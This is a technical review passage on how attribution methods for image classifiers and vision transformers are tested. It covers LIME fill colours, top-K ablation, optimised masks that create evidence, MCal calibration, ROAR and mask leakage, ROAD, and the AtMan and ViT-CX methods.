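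One response is to give less weight to unfamiliar images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) modifies RISE, occlusion and LIME by multiplying each prediction by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1. The score depends on how closely the network's features for the altered image match those of the nearest class, and it is 0 if they match no better than those of a fully grey image. But covering a dog's face also weakens the match by removing evidence, so the correction can't distinguish lost evidence from an image that merely looks strange.

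### LIME under eight colours

Jain and colleagues measured how much the fill affects LIME's maps, using the ResNet-50 and ViT-S from their experiments on predictions. For each image, LIME made 1,000 altered versions and fitted a ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps the coefficients small, to the logit of the originally predicted label. For the ResNet, they repeated this with eight fill colours (black, white and six strong colours), made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. These colours form 28 pairs. They averaged the results over 10,000 images.

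For each pair, they compared the top $k$ patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two top-20 lists share 10 patches, the similarity is 10/30 = 0.33. Two random top-20 lists out of 196 patches share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05. This chance level rises with $k$ and reaches 0.33 for the top 98, so a similarity is hard to interpret without the chance level for the same $k$.

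The ResNet's maps agreed across colours barely more than random maps did. A uniform penalty would not have changed the patch rankings, so this result suggests one of two more harmful problems, either that penalties differed between patches or that the evidence was too weak to distinguish from noise.

Some disagreement between attributions made with different fill colours is legitimate. A yellow fill removes less from a school bus than a blue one, and a network may depend on the yellow. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, swapped the colour channels of photographs that VGG16, an older convolutional network, had classified correctly. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. But only 80 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had at least three quarters of these images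 change label, so dependence on colour is unlikely to explain near-random agreement across the whole dataset.

Some of the disagreement may also come from LIME's random sampling, since two runs with the same colour but different random selections of patches would not agree perfectly. Comparing two such runs would show how much of the disagreement is due to colour.

If LIME uses the same selections of patches each time, the ViT's maps with dropped tokens are identical for all eight colours, because no fill colour enters the computation. This consistency is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always gave the top left patch the highest score would be just as consistent.

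The same ViT-S with its patches painted over is a more informative case, because the network stays fixed and the colours can affect the maps. Jain and colleagues plot it for comparison but draw no conclusion from it. The agreement should be intermediate, since the bias in this network's predictions was also intermediate.

### Testing maps from other networks

Agreement between maps leaves open whether any of them describes the network. To test this, Jain and colleagues removed the $K$ patches with the highest scores and counted how many images kept their original label, a procedure called the top-K ablation test. They tried four sets of maps on each network:

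- LIME maps of the network itself
- LIME maps of a network with the same architecture, trained from another random seed
- LIME maps of the other architecture
- random maps

On the ResNet, all four sets of maps changed the labels at about the same rate. On the ViT, the ViT's own maps changed them fastest, followed by the maps from the other seed. The ResNet's maps and the random ones had little effect.

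*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* cites this work as evidence that importance scores from models with high missingness bias fail the top-K test. For the ResNet, it is more accurate to say that the test failed, because it cannot distinguish a good map from a bad one if removing random patches changes the label as quickly as removing the best ones. The disagreement across colours is better evidence that the ResNet's maps are poor.

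A further experiment supports this reading. Jain and colleagues ran the test on networks trained with half of the patches missing. The four sets of maps now had different effects on the ResNet, and its own maps did best. The results for the ViT hardly changed.

The comparison between seeds is the most useful part of the ViT result. Two networks with the same architecture and training data probably rely on similar parts of an image. A map that only outlined the object in the image would work about equally well on both, so the advantage of a network's own maps suggests that they contain information specific to that network.

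However, it may not be the evidence that the network uses on full images. Both LIME and the test used to grade its maps dropped tokens. How a network reacts to missing tokens can depend on its seed, as in Hase and colleagues' example of the mask token. A map that captured this reaction would also do best on its own network.

The ResNet results are some evidence against this objection. LIME and the test both painted over patches, but this shared operation gave the ResNet's own maps no visible advantage. However, the ResNet's predicted labels changed so quickly that there was little room for an advantage to appear. A stronger check on the ViT would be to make maps by dropping tokens and grade them with a different operation.

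The poor result of the ResNet's maps on the ViT is also hard to interpret. The two networks may rely on different parts of the image, or the ResNet's maps may be too noisy to describe any network well. Noise is probably a large part of the explanation, because the maps agreed so little across colours.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with superpixels instead of square patches. The maps were again harder to tell apart on the ResNet, but removing random superpixels also affected the ViT more than removing random patches. They attribute this to the superpixels' larger average size, though their rule of dropping every token a superpixel touches probably adds to the effect.

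For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi report that LIME scores match the most salient features of an image better with layer masking than with black or grey fills. This is consistent with layer masking having a smaller side effect, but it doesn't establish that the scores are faithful to the model. Jain and colleagues give the same caution about their ViT maps, which highlighted the foreground more often than the ResNet's did.

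### Masks that create their own evidence

Some methods search for a mask directly instead of averaging over random ones. Jain and colleagues tested one such method, by Fong and Vedaldi, on the ResNet. It uses gradients to adjust a 14 by 14 grid of weights so that a small amount of black lowers the label's probability as much as possible. In the top-K test, its maps did no better than random ones. Jain and colleagues could not combine the method with dropped tokens, because the search needs fractional weights and a token can only be kept or dropped.

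A search can also find patterns that push the network towards a label without showing anything of the object, much as adversarial images do. Random removal largely avoids this risk. Wagner and colleagues call such patterns adversarial evidence and tested for them with 1,000 photographs. They started from an empty image and restored parts of the photograph to maximise the probability of a label that the network considered very unlikely. The search succeeded every time on all four convolutional networks. In one case, a network assigned a probability of 1 to "limousine" for a partly restored picture of an agama, a kind of lizard. When they blocked updates that would activate a neuron more strongly than the original photograph had, the success rate fell to between 0% and 0.2%.

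Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, extend this kind of test to a vision transformer. Their optimiser directly improves a map's score on the insertion test. It gives each pixel a weight between 0 (fill) and 1 (the original pixel) and adjusts the weights to raise the target label's logit. It produces five masks, which leave from 10% to 90% of the image visible, each contained in the next larger one. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

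On DeiT-S, these maps reached an insertion area of 0.844, compared with 0.596 for the best of five existing methods. The deletion scores gave little sign that anything was wrong, since the optimised maps scored 0.184, within the existing methods' range of 0.061 to 0.243.

Zhang and McMillan suspected that the network reached the right label for the partial images by a different internal route than for the full photograph, a problem they call pathway rerouting. Their remedy leaves the network unchanged but modifies the search so that, when computing gradients, it blocks any contribution that would move an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. In DeiT-Small, they applied this rule to the attention module's output in all 12 layers. The insertion area fell to 0.609, still slightly above that of the existing methods.

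They then ran both versions of the search on an all-black image. They optimised new masks for this image, rather than reusing masks from photographs, to produce each of the 999 labels that the network did not already assign to it. The fill was the mean colour, a dull grey, so the masks could form patterns by mixing it with black. A trial succeeded if the requested label became the network's top prediction.

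The unconstrained search succeeded for 994 of the 999 labels (99.5%), and the constrained search succeeded for one (0.1%). No photograph was used, so the evidence for those 994 labels came entirely from black and grey patterns the optimiser created. DeiT-Small tolerates random black squares well, but it is still vulnerable to masks designed to exploit its responses.

The low success rate of the constrained search does not establish that the constrained maps are faithful on photographs. On a black canvas, the rule keeps the activations close to those of a plain black image, so the optimiser has very little it can use to produce another label. The check can still expose a bad constraint. With a weaker rule, which only stopped activations from falling below their original values, the search succeeded for 95.2% of labels on VGG16.

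It also does not show how much of the 0.844 on photographs came from invented evidence. To examine this, Zhang and McMillan compared the network's activations on partial and full photographs. In the last attention module, the mean squared difference was 0.260 for the unconstrained maps and 0.116 for the constrained ones. The constraint acts directly on those activations, though, so it was likely to reduce this difference.

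Their other test on photographs depends less on the constraint. They identified the patch tokens whose masking most reduced the original prediction, kept them masked throughout the insertion test and recorded what share of the insertion area remained. A map that relies on the original evidence should lose much of its score. The share was 0.453 for the unconstrained maps and 0.397 for the constrained ones, a small but statistically clear difference. AttnLRP, a method that traces relevance backwards through the network without optimising any mask, had a share of 0.467. This test therefore gives no reason to single out the unconstrained maps, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that it separates methods poorly on the transformer. A similar test that switched off internal channels in two convolutional networks separated the methods clearly. About 0.8 of the area remained for the unconstrained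 maps and less than 0.5 for all the others.

The black-canvas result is weak evidence about LIME or leave-one-out on a transformer, because those methods switch whole patches on or off without following gradients, while the optimiser adjusts 50,176 pixels to reach a chosen label. It also does not compare pixel occlusion with attention masking, because both searches blend pixels. An optimiser that could only drop tokens from a black canvas would control only the positions of identical black patches, which should make a chosen label much harder to produce. Zhang and McMillan did not test this.

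## Experiments that retrain or correct the model

If a network is unreliable on partial images because it never trained on any, researchers can adapt it to them. But an explanation of the adapted network may no longer describe the original. This risk depends on how much of the network changes and on whether the adapted version is used to produce the explanations or only to evaluate them.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

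The smallest change leaves the network alone and corrects its outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* introduces a method of this kind, called MCal. For a partial image $x'$, the frozen network $f$ produces a list of logits $z = f(x')$, one for each of $m$ labels. MCal replaces them with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is an $m$ by $m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. With four labels, that makes 20 numbers to learn. If black patches always added 3 to the logit for "healthy", MCal could subtract 3 and undo the effect exactly.

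MCal learns $W$ and $b$ from pairs of intact images $x$ and partial versions $x'$. It minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \text{softmax}(Wf(x') + b)_{c(x)}\big]$$

where $c(x)$ is the label that the network gives the intact image. With $u = Wz + b$, the loss for one pair is $\log\sum_k e^{u_k} - u_c$. The network is frozen, so $z$ is fixed and $u$ is linear in $W$ and $b$. The first term is a convex function of $u$ and the second is linear, so the loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, and so is its average over all pairs. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. In the paper's timed runs, fitting took five seconds or less.

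The bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing, so the paper recommends a separate $W$ and $b$ for each fraction removed, with each partial image corrected using the pair for the nearest fraction. A single correction for all fractions worked less well. The image experiments use fractions from 0 to 15/16 in steps of 1/16.

The paper measures the bias by using the KL divergence to compare how often the network predicts each label on partial and intact images. If the network predicts two labels equally often on intact images, a divergence of 0.170 means that one of them makes up about 78% of the predictions on partial images, and 0.0088 means about 57%. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16 classifiers on three kinds of medical image. "No correction" means replacing removed patches with black, and "retraining" means fine-tuning the network on images where each patch has a 50%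 chance of being removed.

| Images | No correction | Mean-colour fill | Retraining | Attention masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue (BreakHis) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |

Although attention masking removes all of a patch's content, it lowered the bias only slightly on the X-rays and the tissue images, and raised it on the brain scans. However, MCal and the retrained network were both trained on partial images, while the network with attention masking was not. Covert and colleagues found that masking worked much better after fine-tuning. The table doesn't include attention masking followed by a correction, so it can't show which removal operation is best once the network or its outputs have been adapted.

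MCal may also have outperformed retraining because it had a separate correction for each fraction removed, while retraining produced one network for all of them. According to the paper's appendix, a single MCal correction typically does worse than retraining.

### Is the bias superficial?

The paper says the bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the network's outputs, because a linear correction of the logits removes most of the measured bias. Matching the class frequencies is weak evidence for this, since a classifier that tossed a coin would also match them if half of the scans showed a tumour.

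Accuracy is a better check because it counts individual images, and the paper reports that MCal's accuracy is comparable to the original network's or better at every fraction removed. But MCal receives only the logits and that fraction, so two partial images that match on both get the same corrected output, even if the tumour is visible in one and hidden in the other. If black patches disrupt the earlier layers so much that the logits no longer distinguish these cases, no correction of the logits can do so.

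The measure can also count lost evidence as bias. Suppose that 60% of scans are healthy and we remove every patch. The conditional average then gives "healthy" a probability of 0.6 for every blank image, which is the best possible answer. But the measure counts only the top label, so "healthy" makes up 100% of the predictions and the measured bias is $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$. Even an ideal removal operation would therefore have a high measured bias on nearly empty images, which may explain part of attention masking's high scores. At least some of the bias is real, though, because predictions on the brain scans shifted towards "healthy" even when the removal kept the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

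A related concern is that MCal is always trained to predict the intact image's label, even when the removed patches contained all the evidence for it. This doesn't necessarily make MCal predict tumours that are no longer visible. If 70 of 100 partial images with the same logits came from scans labelled "tumour", the loss is lowest when the corrected probability is 0.70. A flexible enough correction would learn how likely the original label is, given the logits. The surrogate of Covert and colleagues has a similar target, but it can use all the remaining patches, whereas MCal has only a few logits per image. In both cases, the adapted model learns to estimate what was missing, which the original network was never trained to do.

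The paper also tested whether MCal improves LIME and SHAP explanations, using brain scans and a single correction for all fractions. Sufficiency, the fall in confidence when only the top-ranked patches remain, was lower with MCal for both methods, which the paper interprets as more accurate importance scores. Sensitivity, the fall in confidence when the top-ranked patches are removed, was also lower, which the paper interprets as robustness. But deletion tests usually assume that removing important patches should cause a large fall, and by that standard the lower sensitivity counts against the explanations.

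Both measures would fall if MCal's outputs changed less whenever any patches were missing, and MCal is trained to reduce those changes. The results therefore don't establish that LIME and SHAP ranked the patches better. Scoring random rankings with and without MCal would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to the explanations.

$b$ can't change how Shapley values of a logit rank the patches, because the amount it adds to the logit depends only on the fraction of patches removed. Any change in the ranking must come from $W$, which mixes the logits of different labels.

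### Retraining for every explanation method

Unlike MCal, remove-and-retrain (ROAR) leaves the model that produces the explanations unchanged and trains new models to test those explanations. Hooker and colleagues compute an attribution map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-ranked pixels were the important ones, accuracy should be low. They repeat the training five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels removed.

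ROAR trains a new network on images with the same kind of holes as the test images, so unfamiliar holes no longer explain a fall in accuracy. ROAR also gave the correct result on artificial data with 16 features, 12 of them useless. When the useless features were removed first, accuracy didn't fall until all 12, or 75% of the features, were gone.

The drawback is that the new network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. In the earlier two-patch example, the patches always match and the model uses only patch 1. A faithful map ranks patch 1 first, so ROAR removes it. The new network learns to use patch 2 instead, so accuracy stays perfect and the faithful map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy has been removed.

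*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations that compare two labels, describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a retrained network is only a surrogate and may not be very useful for interpreting the original. Retraining accustoms the network to images with missing regions, but the experiment then tests what any network could learn from the remaining pixels rather than how the original network behaves.

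### When the hole gives away the answer

The holes can carry information about the label, a problem called mask leakage. If a map outlines a dog precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped silhouette, which a new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the precise map a poor score.

A mask can leak the label through its position as well as its outline. Suppose a method hid the top left patch in every photograph of a dog and the top right patch in every photograph of a cat. A retrained network could then classify the images perfectly from the position of the hidden patch alone. This extreme case is possible in principle because many explanation methods take a label as input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath show in *Don't be fooled* that such methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM (which combines a network's internal features using gradients),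 can leak information about the label being explained. When Covert and colleagues ran ROAR, they computed every map for the image's true label, so the masks depended on that label even in the test set.

Their experiment on ImageNette suggests that leakage can reverse a ranking of explanation methods. They compared existing methods with ViT Shapley, a second transformer they had trained to estimate Shapley values in a single run. For each method, they removed between 1 and 182 patches in order of importance and measured accuracy with four kinds of evaluator. A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation.

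| Network that classifies the partial images | What it learned from | Result for ViT Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of the classifier | The original's predictions, with random patches masked | Fastest fall |
| Separate evaluator | True labels, with random patches masked | Fastest fall |
| New network for each method, as in ROAR | True labels, with that method's top patches removed | Several methods fell faster |
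| The same, without position embeddings | True labels, with that method's top patches removed | Fastest fall with few patches removed |

ViT Shapley trained on values from the fine-tuned copy, so it probably had an advantage when that copy was the evaluator. The separate evaluator is a stronger check because it had no connection to the original classifier. Both evaluators trained on random masks, so neither could learn a link between the masks and the labels.

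With masked retraining, ViT Shapley lost its lead. Covert and colleagues think this was probably because the positions of its removed patches revealed the object's location and shape. To test this, they retrained without position embeddings, so that the vision transformer processed the patches as an unordered collection and couldn't tell where patches were missing. ViT Shapley then regained its lead when few patches were missing. Both results also appeared with a smaller transformer.

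This supports leakage as the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. Without position embeddings, the network also loses the layout of the visible patches, so it has less redundant evidence when important patches are removed, which could make accuracy fall faster. A more direct test would be to train a network on the masks alone, without the pictures. Any accuracy above the 10% expected by chance on ImageNette's ten classes would have to come from leakage.

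Leakage should have the opposite effect when the test keeps the important patches instead of removing them, because high accuracy then raises a map's score and an informative outline can improve accuracy. Consistent with this, when Covert and colleagues inserted patches from most to least important, ViT Shapley did best with all four evaluators, including masked retraining with position embeddings.

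*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps. Blurring a finished map can improve its score, even though it adds no information about the network. A plausible reason is that ROAR removes whole regions when the map is blurred, including neighbouring pixels that would otherwise give the new network the same evidence.

### Removing the wrong sign

ROAR often ranks well-known explanation methods below random removal. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes much of this to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores are removed last, even though they can contain a lot of information about the label.

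They show how this can happen even to a feature that supports the correct label. Suppose three labels, "kite", "hawk" and "eagle", start with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.33. A patch of feathers adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to each of the others. The probability of "kite" falls to 0.16, so the patch gets a negative attribution for "kite", even though it is good evidence that the picture shows a bird. After ROAR removes the positive evidence, the feathers remain and a new network can learn from them.

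Cai and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to remove pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores. The other is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and then retrain, in which case a good map should produce high accuracy. This version tests whether the evidence a map found is useful, rather than whether the map found all the useful evidence, so an unused copy elsewhere in the image no longer counts against the map.

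One study tested three gradient methods on three small image collections, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, all three did worse than random. When the top 10% of pixels were kept instead, integrated gradients consistently did best, as the researchers had expected from its theory. But this result is not fully independent evidence for the theory, because they filled the removed pixels with the same blank input that integrated gradients uses as its baseline. Leakage can also raise a map's score when the top pixels are kept.

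They also tried fine-tuning only the network's last layer, on 10% of the training images, to save time and stay closer to the original network. They estimate this is 100 times faster than full retraining. They applied it to ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, and scored each method by the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing its top-ranked pixels.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
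|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Cai and colleagues had expected integrated gradients to do well, but it was barely better than random on the transformer. This time they blame the method instead of the test. They suggest that gradients may stay nearly flat along much of the path from the blank input to the image, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, for example, integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1) when the path starts at (0, 0), although changing either input alone would change the output. Noise makes the path less straight, which could explain why the method recovers when noise is added. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the test can't confirm them because it is also what revealed the problem.

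### Filling the holes so that nobody can see them

Another way to prevent leakage is to make the removed regions hard to detect. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed region strongly affected the results of pixel-removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours may also be missing, so the method solves for all the missing values together. In a single row, two missing pixels between values of 0.2 and 0.8 would become 0.4 and 0.6. ROAD then adds a little noise, which makes the filled region harder to recognise by its smoothness.

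ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, which reduces computation by up to 99%. To check whether skipping this step changes the results, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, using the same fill. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first.

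This agreement suggests that the fill removes most of the need to retrain, at least for ranking methods, but it doesn't show that either ranking is faithful. Because the fill uses the surrounding image, it can partly restore removed snow, as a generator does. When the region is large, the surrounding pixels contain little information about its middle, so the fill becomes a blur that few photographs contain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD shares ROAR's preference for blurry maps.

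### One missing patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune a network once and use it to evaluate every attribution method. They divide each image into 16 large patches and train for 30 epochs, filling one random patch with the mean colour in half of the training images. They leave the other half intact so that the network remains accustomed to whole images.

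For each test image, they then remove one patch at a time and record how much the logit of the correct label drops. They add up the attribution scores inside each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops. For instance, if removing each of four patches lowers the logit by 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the patches' attribution sums are 5, 1, 2 and 0, only the middle two are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8. The average over all images is the in-domain single deletion score.

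Their masks can't leak the label, because the missing patch is chosen without regard to the image. In terms of information theory, the information that a mask $M$ carries about the class $C$ is

$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. If the mask is independent of the class, the two terms are equal and the information is zero.

The fine-tuning also gives a rough estimate of how much harm the grey patches did. For each image, Hesse and colleagues removed the patch whose absence did the most damage.

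| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch missing, before | Worst patch missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |

After fine-tuning, the loss from removing a patch fell from 23.5 points to 18.2 for the ViT, a drop of roughly a quarter, and from 34.2 to 23.0 for the ResNet, a drop of roughly a third. The remaining loss probably comes mostly from the missing evidence. This split is only approximate, since fine-tuning may also have taught the networks to use other parts of the image.

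Fine-tuning the network changed the ranking of the explanation methods only moderately, with a correlation of 0.89 between the rankings before and after. The choice of fill hardly mattered. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested a ResNet-50 with random noise or blur as the fill, the rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking. These rankings are much more stable than the deletion rankings in *Back to the Baseline*, but here only one sixteenth of the image is missing and the network has trained with the fill.

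The test is more stable but also narrower. Leave-one-out on the same 16 patches would get a perfect score, because it computes the same quantities that the test uses as the correct answer. The score therefore measures how closely a map agrees with leave-one-out, which can miss redundant patches. A map of Shapley values could lose points for correctly crediting those patches.

This may also be part of why attribution methods scored lower on the ViT than on the ResNet. If a transformer compensates well for any single missing patch, many of the 16 falls will be small and their order will be hard to predict. Hesse and colleagues used only pixel fills, but the same procedure would work with attention masking if the network were also fine-tuned with masked patches.

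### Which network does the explanation describe?

Hesse and colleagues compute the maps on the same adapted network that they use to test them, so the maps and the test describe the same model. ROAR computes maps on the original network but tests them on other networks. This mismatch is greatest for ROAR because it trains each new network from scratch and tests different explanation methods on different networks.

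A match within the test doesn't establish that the results apply to the original network. Hesse and colleagues compared the probability of the correct label before and after fine-tuning. The average difference was 0.049 for a ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, compared with 0.133 between the two original networks. Grad-CAM maps also differed much less before and after fine-tuning than between architectures. This is good evidence that mild fine-tuning preserves much of a network's behaviour, although these comparisons didn't include the ViT.

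Even if an adapted network makes the same predictions as the original on whole images, it can rely on different patches. Freezing most of the network reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that, in the two-patch example, the frozen layers detect both patches but the last layer gives patch 2 a weight of zero. Fine-tuning the last layer can make that weight positive, so that the adapted network uses evidence the original didn't. MCal can change less because it only recombines the final logits, but the corrected logit for one label can still depend on evidence that originally affected only another label's logit.

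The problem disappears if the adapted network replaces the original in use. Hesse and colleagues suggest this for their fine-tuned models, whose accuracy on intact images changed little or improved. The MCal paper also describes deploying the corrected classifier. Both approaches are close to the remedy proposed by Hase and colleagues, which is to train the model on partial inputs and explain that same model.

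An auditor examining a system already in use doesn't have this option. The auditor can use an adapted network to estimate what the original relies on, and the estimate is most trustworthy where both networks can be tested. They can be compared when only a few patches are missing, because the original's predictions are still fairly reliable then. If the two networks respond differently to the same small removals, the adapted network's explanation shouldn't be attributed to the original.

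## Explanation methods that intervene on tokens, attention or activations

Some explanation methods act inside the transformer, on its tokens, attention scores or activations (the vectors that tokens hold after each layer). Most leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so an auditor can apply them to the network already in use. Nearly all the evidence about these methods comes from the papers that introduced them. These papers are good sources on how a method works but weaker ones on how it compares with others, because the authors choose the networks, fills and scores.

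In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) reported better deletion and insertion areas for their method than for every other method they tested, including Grad-CAM, on each of three vision transformers. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared ViT-CX with their own method and found that ViT-CX did worse than Grad-CAM on two of four networks. The two papers used different networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a method's success in its own paper may predict little about how it performs elsewhere.

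### Turning attention down instead of off

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for explaining large models that write text about an image. Gradient methods can more than double the memory such a model needs, whereas AtMan only runs the model forwards. It records the loss for a target word (the negative logarithm of the word's probability), then suppresses one input token at a time and measures how much the loss changes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the loss for "fries" starts at 1.72. Suppressing "burgers" gives the highest score, 14.2, so AtMan marks it as the most important word.

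To suppress token $i$, AtMan multiplies every attention score directed at it by the same factor, in every head and every layer:

$$\tilde s_{ki} = (1-f)\,s_{ki}, \qquad f = 0.9$$

Suppressing a single token often fails on images, because an object covers many patches and the others still show it. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens that resemble token $i$. If the cosine similarity $c$ between a token's embedding and that of token $i$ is at least 0.7, AtMan multiplies that token's attention scores by $1 - 0.9c$, which is 0.1 for an identical token and 0.37 for one at the threshold. A patch's relevance score therefore describes the whole group of patches similar to it. In a photograph of two similar dogs, AtMan may suppress both at once and be unable to show which one the model used.

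Because the multiplication happens before the softmax, it does not fully remove a token. Even a token with a score of 0 gets some attention, as a zeroed embedding does. In the earlier example with three patches, multiplying A's score of 2 by 0.1 lowers its share of the attention from 0.61 to 0.21, and A's unchanged value vector still contributes to the output.

Multiplication also has the wrong effect on negative scores. A score of −3 becomes −0.3, which is higher, so the token that AtMan is supposed to suppress gains attention. This can happen even to the most attended patch, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Lowering all four scores by 3 leaves the attention weights as they were but reverses the effect of AtMan:

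| Scores for class token, A, B, C | A's weight before | A's weight after multiplying its score by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| −3, −1, −2, −3 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

In a standard vision transformer, adding one fixed vector to every key shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount. Two networks that differ only in this way give identical outputs for every image, yet AtMan can produce different maps for them. How often this matters in practice depends on how many scores are negative, which the AtMan experiments did not measure.

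Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a token with a score of zero still receives attention. They also tried adding the logarithm of the factor to the score instead of multiplying the score by the factor. This multiplies $e^{s}$ by the factor whatever the sign of $s$, and it approaches full masking as the factor approaches zero. It slightly improved the maps from single tokens but slightly worsened the maps from groups of similar tokens, so they kept the original multiplication.

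The AtMan paper also argues that the method avoids the distribution shift caused by obscuring the input, because it leaves the value vectors unchanged. AtMan does keep the input intact, but it shrinks one column of attention scores to a tenth in every layer, which never happens during training. The distribution shift therefore occurs in the internal states instead of the image.

AtMan's main image test used the MAGMA model and 27,871 photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Precision was the share of a map's total score that fell inside the outline. AtMan reached 65.5%, compared with 60.5% for integrated gradients and 58.3% for a gradient method designed for transformers. But the outlines covered 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would reach about 56%. That uniform map would also get perfect recall under the paper's definition, while AtMan's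 recall was 15.7%. Neither precision nor recall measures faithfulness here, since a model may rely on the background. The factor and the similarity threshold were also chosen to maximize precision and recall on a sample from the same collection.

In the same search, fully masking tokens did worse than weakening them. But the masking covered single tokens, while AtMan's best settings covered groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of completely blocking attention.

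In MAGMA, AtMan also intervenes only after a separate image encoder has processed the image, and that encoder may already have mixed content between patches. Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan inside the image encoder of another model, BLIP, where its precision was 64.6%, compared with 59.7% for the transformer-specific gradient method.

AtMan needs one run of the model for each token it explains, or 144 for an image in MAGMA. In a realistic setting, this took one to three seconds of computing, about ten times as long as the gradient method, but used hardly more memory than an ordinary run.

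### Masks taken from the network's own features

RISE runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked images, and most of the masks cut across objects. ViT-CX makes its masks from the patch tokens instead. After the attention step of the last layer in ViT-B, each of the 196 tokens has 768 entries. Taking the same entry from every token gives a 14 by 14 map, which ViT-CX enlarges to the size of the image and rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Many of the 768 maps are nearly identical, so clustering merges them into about 63. ViT-CX multiplies the image by each mask, runs the classifier on the result, and gives each pixel the sum of the resulting probabilities, weighted by how visible the pixel was under each mask.

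ViT-CX therefore uses information from the tokens but removes pixels, so it has the side effects of pixel occlusion, including mask leakage, which can occur even without retraining. When Xie and colleagues masked the fish in a photograph of a goldfish and kept the background, the network still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the black pixels formed the outline of a fish.

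To fix this, they add weak random noise to the hidden pixels, which cuts the probability to 0.005. Noise can lower the probability by itself, so they also measure the drop it causes on the unmasked photograph (0.998 − 0.991 = 0.007) and add it back, for a final score of 0.012. The correction assumes that noise causes the same drop for an intact fish as for a black silhouette. It may not, but 0.012 is still a far more sensible score than 0.973 for a mask that hides the fish.

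ViT-CX must also handle redundant evidence. For 21% of ImageNet's validation images, the average score over all masks was above 0.9, because many parts of the picture were each enough for the correct label. Xie and colleagues call this causal overdetermination. When every mask scores about 0.95, a pixel visible in 40 masks gets a total of about 38, and a pixel visible in 20 gets about 19. The map then shows how many masks left each pixel visible and gives almost no information about the network.

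Dividing each total by the number of masks that showed the pixel gives 0.95 in both cases. Petsiuk and colleagues had already included this division in RISE to correct for uneven random sampling. ViT-CX then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. On an image with redundant evidence, the contrast between a bright patch and a dark one may therefore represent only a small change in probability, and the colours no longer show the size of that change.

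The two corrections account for much of the method's success. On DeiT-B, the deletion area (lower is better) was 0.211 with both, 0.281 without the noise, 0.303 without the division and 0.339 without either. The best attention-based rival had 0.240, so ViT-CX needed both corrections to beat it. Xie and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels and by inserting them into an empty canvas, so both the explanation and the test rely on pixel occlusion. An explanation takes about one second.

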